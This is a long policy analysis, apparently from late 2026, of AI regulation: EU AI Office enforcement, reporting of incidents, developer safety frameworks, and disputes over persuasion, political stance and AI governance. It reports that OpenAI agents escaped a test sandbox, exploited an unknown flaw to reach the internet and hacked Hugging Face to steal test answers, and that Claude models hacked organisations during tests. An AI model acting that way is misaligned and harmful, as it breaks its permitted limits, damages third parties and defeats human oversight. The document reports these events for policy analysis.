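Courts work best when a government action lasts long enough for someone to challenge it. The Fable order lasted 19 days, while Anthropic's case against the Pentagon has taken most of a year. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on military questions, as the appeals court did in September.

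In the 1970s, after a Senate investigation revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists, the US Congress set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies and a special court to approve surveillance. The new Congress could do something similar for AI. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic leaders have promised investigations into surveillance and the government's use of technology. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law that limits the president will need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

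Procurement terms can loosen or tighten limits on how governments use AI. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the US government has proposed standard terms that would let it freely use the AI it buys. Congress could instead restrict that use, for example by barring agencies from buying AI systems for mass surveillance of Americans. An agency couldn't avoid this limit by changing supplier, because the law would bind the agency itself.

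A duty on AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would come closest to replacing the check that the KGB unit provided in 1991. Soldiers in many countries must already refuse plainly illegal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law in the same way. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI for national security to be "controllable" and to operate lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These requirements conflict when a commander gives an unlawful order, and the summary of the memorandum includes no rule for which should prevail.

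Someone would also have to decide what counts as unlawful. The government could fairly object to letting the developer decide, since that would give a private company a veto over its orders. But the safeguard would not constrain the president if the president made the decision. A legislature could write a short list of plain cases, such as firing on peaceful protesters or arresting members of parliament to prevent a vote, and have the system send doubtful orders to a military lawyer.

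Mistaken refusals would be a real problem. If a system received a million orders a year, ten of them plainly unlawful, and wrongly refused one lawful order in a thousand, it would make about 1,000 mistaken refusals a year, some of them perhaps in combat. Inspectors who report to the legislature could measure how often the system refuses lawful orders and obeys unlawful ones by giving it mock orders before the armed forces adopt it and after every update.

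## Whether regulators can enforce the rules on AI models

The European Commission's AI Office can already demand to test a company's model, while testing a government's AI with mock orders is still a proposal. According to EUbusiness, the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it planned to spend the year before that helping companies comply.

### From a request to a fine

The Office has four main powers, which it would normally use in this order:

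1. **Request for information.** The Office can require a company to hand over documents by a deadline. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers risks a fine.
2. **Evaluation.** The Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives the two permitted grounds: the company's documents are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.
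3. **Corrective order.** The Commission can make a company reduce a risk or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. They can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

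Under the regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the European market. In urgent cases, it can do so even before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence initially points to a breach. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex (2026) that the Office has no such power. His other point, that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet, is harder to answer.

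### What the Office has done

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

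The Office's most important case concerns AI agents that escaped from tests. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

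Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. It had not opened them by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still studying the replies. So far, the Office has publicly used only the mildest of its four powers.

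### Evidence that companies produce themselves

After OpenAI's agent escaped, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." But Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Even if the officials are right, they knew because the companies chose to tell them.

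Companies also decide how to measure risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that Astra could have done the task. This is cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails 20. It scores 80% under the first method and 30% under the second. An official who didn't know how refusals were counted would learn very little from comparing the two scores.

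Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a standard list of such choices and make every company state and justify what it chose. Officials would not have to decide which choice was right. The proposal would work best alongside the Office's own tests, since a company can justify a choice well and still carry out the test badly.

The Next Web reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled earlier in 2026 to gain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for those tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said access would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

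The Office also has sources of information that companies do not control. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for users. Businesses that build on a model can file complaints against its developer. These sources help the Office find broken promises and security failures, but an employee is unlikely to notice a small political slant that no one at the company has measured.

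### A small staff

The AI Office has 145 staff, but only 38 work in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If the safety team supervised 15 companies, it would have two or three people for each. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people for that work.

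The European Commission has proposed another 38 posts for its AI Office. AP reported that the Office was already adding them, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 specialists who can warn the Office about systemic risks. They met on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped human control. Most work at universities, though, so they can more easily advise on an investigation than spend six months running one.

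### Models that are still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a test that was supposed to stay inside a sealed environment but did not.

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent acts in the real world.

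Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better. Lawmakers wanted to spare researchers paperwork while their work affected nobody outside their organization, but this escape affected Hugging Face. A court might still find that the wording protects OpenAI if the escape was an accident and the models were not yet on sale. The exemption would not protect a model that OpenAI was already selling, and it is unclear whether one was. MLex describes the models as unreleased, but The Next Web reports that one was Sol, the company's flagship.

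Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The case would then depend on what the companies should have foreseen rather than on what the agents did, but the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied during that research.

### Washington and the companies that did not sign

After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the dispute. The Google fine is evidence that the Commission will act despite such threats. But it would be hard to tell whether threats had delayed or prevented an AI case, because the Commission does not have to explain why it has not opened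 one, and a delay of a month or two can have ordinary causes.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Soares reports that X signed only the safety chapter, which matters little for systemic risk because that chapter covers it. Meta's refusal matters more. The AI Act still binds Meta, but Meta has to show in its own way that it complies, so the Office must first decide what the Act requires and then whether Meta has done it. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines in days.

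### Why slow harms set off no alarm

A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter must send the AI Office a first report soon after it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model contributed to a serious incident:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
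| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines suit the Hugging Face attack, which happened at a particular time and had an identifiable victim, but not a gradual change in public opinion. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' trust in the courts by a tenth of a point a month on a 100-point scale. After four years, trust has fallen by almost five points, but because no single month stands out, the company never learns of an incident and no deadline starts.

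Some such harms count as infringements of fundamental rights. If 200 employers used one model to sort job applications and it unfairly rejected older applicants, the developer would have to report the model's part in this, because EU law prohibits age discrimination at work. But the developer might learn of the problem only from a court ruling or a research paper several years later. The 15-day reporting period would start then, after thousands of people had already lost the chance of a job.

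The rule helps much less with shared reality and the balance of power. The Code refers to breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the rule applies only when somebody has broken a law. EU law does not generally require a private AI assistant to give both sides of a hospital referendum equal space. A ministry that becomes dependent on one supplier probably infringes nobody's rights. Unlawful police surveillance would count, but the police may keep it secret from the company whose model they use.

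Detecting slow harms depends on reports that are due on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. The Code already generally requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Office could ask for each update to include the model's answers to the same few hundred political questions. Drift too small to notice in one report would then become visible over several.

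### How firm the companies' own promises are

Both the Code and California's SB 53 rely heavily on developers' safety frameworks. Two groups of researchers have measured how much companies commit to in these frameworks.

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers assigned the scores and two others checked them for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one competitor has already promised to take.

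The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behaved, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. SaferAI also deliberately set a demanding standard, campaigns for firm enforcement, and helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking is partly out of date because Anthropic replaced its scored framework in February 2026.

Companies can also change their promises without making the changes clear. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and traced 710 commitments. Companies had published some account of what they changed for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 substantive changes. For 64% of these changes, the account did not describe both what had changed and in which direction. Under a more lenient standard that required only a mention of the general type of change, 30% were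 undisclosed.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally concerned AI that would speed up research substantially, for instance by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The company removed the number when it revised the threshold, but its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This makes the overall change look worse than it was, because it excludes 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumbered the 230 that companies weakened, removed or relocated. It is more troubling that companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

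These numbers are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and several of the checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample and put the undisclosed share at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The exact rate therefore depends on the coder, but the general finding probably holds.

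The Code requires a changelog that states how and why a framework changed, and California requires a published justification. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general summary. Zhu proposes that companies list every substantive change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. The AI Office needs this list less than the public does, because it receives each new version and can compare it with the old one. The problem is more serious in California, where the law mainly holds large developers to the framework they wrote, so a developer that removes a commitment no longer has to keep it.

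### What the next year would reveal

The best defence of the AI Office is that it has had its powers for only four months. By comparison, the Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the DSA. A regulator can also succeed without fining anyone if companies change what they do because they expect it to act.

There are signs that companies are responding to the AI Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the act, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. But these duties are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, and more than 30 companies still had not published one a year after the duty began. Compliance with these duties is little evidence that regulators can enforce the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic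 risk. The test of that is still whether any company alters or delays a model.

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so the decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test. If the Commission opens proceedings and explains why the exemption for testing does not apply, other developers will know that the Act covers escapes from their laboratories. If it decides that the exemption applies, the Act's scope has a gap that only lawmakers can close.

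The 2027 budget will determine whether the Office gets its 38 extra posts. The Office's treatment of Meta will show whether refusing to sign the Code leads to closer scrutiny or just less paperwork. The Office could also use its power to evaluate a model for the first time. Evaluating cyberattack risks would be easier, because the methods are better and the summer's incidents give the Office an obvious reason to do it. Evaluating harmful manipulation would reveal more about systemic risk, because the Office would have to decide how to measure it instead of waiting for companies to do so.

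## Where norms are agreed and where they are missing

The AI Office cannot measure harmful manipulation until someone decides which persuasion is harmful. People do not agree on a norm for this, and more staff or larger fines would not produce one.

Arguments about AI rules mix disagreements about facts, values and authority. For example, two people may disagree about whether an AI assistant can talk people out of smoking. That is a question of fact, the only one of the three kinds that a large enough trial would settle. If they agree that it can, they may still disagree about whether a company should change people's habits without being asked, which is a question of values. If both approve of that, one may want the health ministry to choose the assistant's goals while the other wants the user to choose them, which is a question of authority.

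| Issue | Main disagreement | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to shared reality | Facts | Whether AI has large or lasting effects on belief outside experiments |
| Gradual disempowerment | Facts | Whether people lose their influence once AI does most of the work |
| Persuasion by AI | Values | Whether honest persuasion can still be wrong |
| Public decisions by AI | Values | Whether better decisions would justify less human control |
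| Private concentration | Values | Whether a company's power is a problem before the company abuses it |
| An assistant's political stance | Authority | Whether the company, the government or the user should set it |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Authority | Who may block it, and who may overrule them |

Most of these issues involve more than one kind of disagreement, but it helps to know which matters most. A new study showing that chatbots are slanted will not change the mind of someone who believes that officials should never judge a chatbot's politics.

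### Where agreement is growing

Experts agree most about outside checks on developers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 specialists rated 27 measures that model providers could take. They judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias.

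Three measures stood out for how many experts thought they would reduce risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, 70 to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would, and 62 to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would. Nearly two-thirds of respondents also put independent audits among their ten preferred measures.

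Only a quarter of the 303 people Uuk and colleagues invited replied. About 13 respondents specialised in democracy, and only six worked in industry. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore do not measure effectiveness gaps, which arise when those assumptions fail. All 27 measures apply to model providers, so respondents could not rate alternatives such as help for courts or local newspapers. Some respondents warned that audits alone might not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

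American politicians and companies have since moved towards outside checks. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to *The AI safety debate* (The Indian Express). Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports.

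Governments have also built a common scientific reference. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the United States is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The report recommends no policies, which probably made it easier for so many governments to take part. It also omits bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI.

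Politicians at least use similar language about human control of AI. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can correct an AI system that goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts check them, and the public benefits. In September, 22 countries had declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G20 in 2025 that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

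The United States and China were among 28 countries that agreed in 2023 to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" on AI risks, as Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported, but the agreement was not binding. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, however, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

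Trump was also technically describing human control, exercised by one person. The term doesn't specify whether voters, a company's board or a president should be in charge, or how much work that control involves. A government could claim human control even if an official approved 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, with 72 seconds for each.

Public opinion in the United States is similarly clear in general but vague in detail. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (The News International, 2026) reports that Americans favoured human control over faster development by 8 to 1 in another poll, and that 72% of voters thought companies should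 be legally responsible for harm their AI causes. The 8-to-1 result probably depends on the question's wording, since few people would choose speed when the alternative is losing control.

People may also want regulation for unrelated reasons. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of Americans worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. A voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about political chatbots can both say the government has done too little, but they want different laws.

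### Where agreement stops

Governments agree much less when they write duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own. It found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none.

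Governments that worry about the same risk still write different rules. On loss of control, ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and an Australian state asks about emergency shutdown. These texts share no threshold, so a company could satisfy one without knowing whether it satisfied the others.

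The twenty jurisdictions also have similar gaps. Fifteen risk-assessment provisions mention democracy or manipulation, but only five mention concentration of power. Each duty to report incidents covers only a single organisation and what it controls. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the sample responsible for combining reports from several companies, so nobody would receive a report of aggregate harm, which appears only across many models.

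The study, a working paper, classifies rules by their legal form, which can mislead. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's "guidance" to mean "obey". Some countries may therefore control AI more tightly than their statutes suggest.

In the US Congress, three bills now compete to regulate frontier AI:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
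| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Set up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

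Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer. The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's informal control of releases into law. That could be an improvement if the law made public the standard a model has to meet.

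Evaluating and blocking models is a suitable way to address the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does little to help a ministry that cannot change its AI supplier, or to correct a slant in ordinary answers that no evaluator would call dangerous. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help a company hacked by an AI agent, but probably not a town whose newspaper closed because residents now get their news from an AI assistant. The bills therefore extend existing agreement about severe harms.

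Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, explains why international agreement is even harder. The United States can regulate its own companies and gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights. Countries also need a common way to establish facts before they can agree on a risk, and trust in the media and scientific institutions has fallen. If AI damages people's shared understanding of facts, countries could also find it harder to agree on how to protect that understanding.

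Chatham House expects a lasting system only after a crisis. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the 22-country declaration came within months of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But a crisis mostly produces agreement about the kind of harm that caused it, and a slow loss of trust may never cause a crisis.

### When persuasion by AI is illegitimate

On one view, persuasion is wrong when it deceives, either through false claims or by hiding who is behind it. On another, it is wrong when it bypasses a person's judgement, even with true statements. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Richard Branson, opposes AI that exploits people's emotional or mental state. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) focuses on the power of a few companies that are building systems that come between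 people and their own thoughts. It argues that the law gives people no enforceable right to freedom of thought.

These answers differ in the case of the assistant that discourages smoking. If it exaggerates the risk of cancer, it deceives users. If it remembers that a user's father died of lung cancer and mentions him whenever the user is tempted to buy cigarettes, everything it says is true and the user may be grateful later, but many people would think it had exploited the user's grief. If it gives only calm, accurate reasons to 100 million smokers who never asked for them, someone worried about deception or exploited emotions has little to object to. Someone worried about power might still object strongly, because the company behind the assistant could choose a political goal next.

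Each answer also rules out too much or too little. A ban on deception would still allow accurate but one-sided persuasion. A ban on using emotion would cover most charity appeals, and an objection to scale would cover public health campaigns.

All three support a rule against covert persuasion, in which a company secretly directs its assistant towards a goal. The company hides its purpose, so users cannot guard their judgement against it and nobody can hold the company to account. Legislators could start by requiring companies to publish any such goal. The rule's effect would be modest, because covert persuasion barely changed opinions in the one long trial so far, and the rule would not cover unintended slant.

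### Who may set an assistant's political stance

Developers now set chatbots' values, mostly through training, and the US government has begun to seek influence over them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from doing business with "woke" chatbots, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. White House officials had tested chatbots with questions such as how many genders there are.

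A government can reasonably choose the software its own staff use, but a developer that trains one model for all its customers may change the model's answers for everyone to keep a government contract. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would go beyond purchasing by requiring audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). The auditors would need an official standard of neutrality.

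A 269-page draft bill from the same Congress, released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would order a study of censorship and of government pressure on AI companies, Hendrix reports. Blackburn's draft treats the companies as the threat to free debate, but this bill treats officials that way. Better measurements of slant would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about whom to trust.

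*How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, opposes government control and calls for developers to train models to be more libertarian. This might protect people from surveillance, but a developer would still be choosing a political philosophy for its users, most of whom are not libertarians.

Letting users choose their assistant's political leaning respects their freedom, but a conservative and a socialist might then stop hearing the same facts. A partial answer is to let users choose which arguments the assistant presents first, but not what it says about settled facts, such as the date of an election or the result of a vote. Many other factual questions are disputed. Economists may disagree about whether a rent cap reduced the supply of housing, for example, and someone has to decide how the assistant should describe their disagreement.

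If each company published its rules in advance, outsiders could check whether the assistant followed them and whether the company had changed them before an election. This would not settle who should decide, but governments and rival parties could accept it without accepting one another's idea of neutrality.

### How much private concentration is too much

Competition lawyers would say that concentration is too great when customers lack a real alternative. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, sets a more demanding standard in a personal essay, *These Parchment Barriers*. He considers concentration of power the most serious long-run risk from AI and, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that governments will stop needing ordinary people. By his standard, people could have too little power even if ten companies were competing.

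The answer also depends on where someone lives. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, a UN scientific panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An American regulator might see five American companies competing fiercely, while a Kenyan minister might see two countries that could cut off the supply of computing power.

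Safety rules can concentrate AI development in fewer companies. Some executives and investors argue that the largest companies' warnings could lead to rules that only those companies can afford to follow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside evaluators and a careful pace but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, The Indian Express reports. Having only a few closely watched developers may be acceptable to people who fear dangerous models but not to those who fear private power.

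Banking regulators have imposed extra requirements on large banks without agreeing on a maximum size. Since 2011 an international board has published a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and these banks must hold extra capital. Governments could likewise impose more duties on AI companies as dependence on them grows. For instance, a company whose model handled more than a quarter of a ministry's cases might have to help the ministry hold a yearly practice of switching to a rival's model. Governments would still have to agree on the threshold, but that is easier than agreeing on a theory of how much power a company should have.

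### Which public decisions AI may make

AI leaders disagreed publicly on this question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic as saying that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

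Executives at rival companies had already taken the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have long claimed it produces better decisions, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", Castro reports. Axios, which published the original story, stood by it.

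All three executives say publicly that they want people to govern. The disagreement is partly about Amodei's earlier remarks, such as saying in February that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that his reply did not address those remarks. They fit his distinction if he meant cars and similar machines. All three companies sell increasingly autonomous products, so their statements are a poor guide to which decisions their customers will hand over to AI.

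The distinction between governing and doing a task is least clear in public administration. Suppose a city lets an AI system choose which 1,000 of its 50,000 rented homes to inspect each year. Each choice is a task, but together the choices amount to housing policy because they determine which tenants get help.

A handover to AI can happen even if nobody favours it. Ball argues in another personal essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, that competition will push human managers aside if they only slow a company down. Queues and tight budgets put similar pressure on ministries.

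In a joint statement on 16 November, the European Group on Ethics and the European Commission's chief scientific advisors recommended letting lower-risk uses of AI advance faster. High-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses would need stronger testing and human oversight, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. On that advice, a city might let AI decide appeals against parking fines, because the city can refund a fine upheld by mistake, but a country should not let AI decide deportations, because a person wrongly sent back to danger may not survive.

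People may object to AI making a decision even when the decision can be reversed. A city can change its budget next year, for example, but residents may still insist that people they can vote out write it. EU data protection law gives individuals a related right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Communities have no comparable right when AI makes thousands of small decisions that add up to a policy.

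### How the norm against nuclear testing came before enforcement

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air. The fallout caused aggregate harm, since it spread across the world and nobody could trace one child's illness to one explosion. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was building up in them, which gave parents visible evidence of the harm.

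Late that year the three governments stopped testing, with no treaty and no inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1963 the three agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, but only North Korea carried out nuclear tests in the 25 years after 1998, and a worldwide network of sensors detected all of them.

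The history suggests that governments can act on a narrow norm while still disagreeing about a wider one, and that measuring a slow harm can help create a norm. It also shows that a norm without enforcement can break down quickly.

A norm like the one against nuclear testing would be harder to establish for AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a change in an assistant's political answers may leave no trace outside the company that made it. Three governments could stop most nuclear testing, while millions of people can download and alter an open model. Banning tests took nothing away from ordinary people, but the skill that lets a model manipulate a voter also lets it teach a child or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Parents who read about strontium-90 in baby teeth knew it was bad, but people persuaded by an assistant will usually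 feel that they have just learned something.
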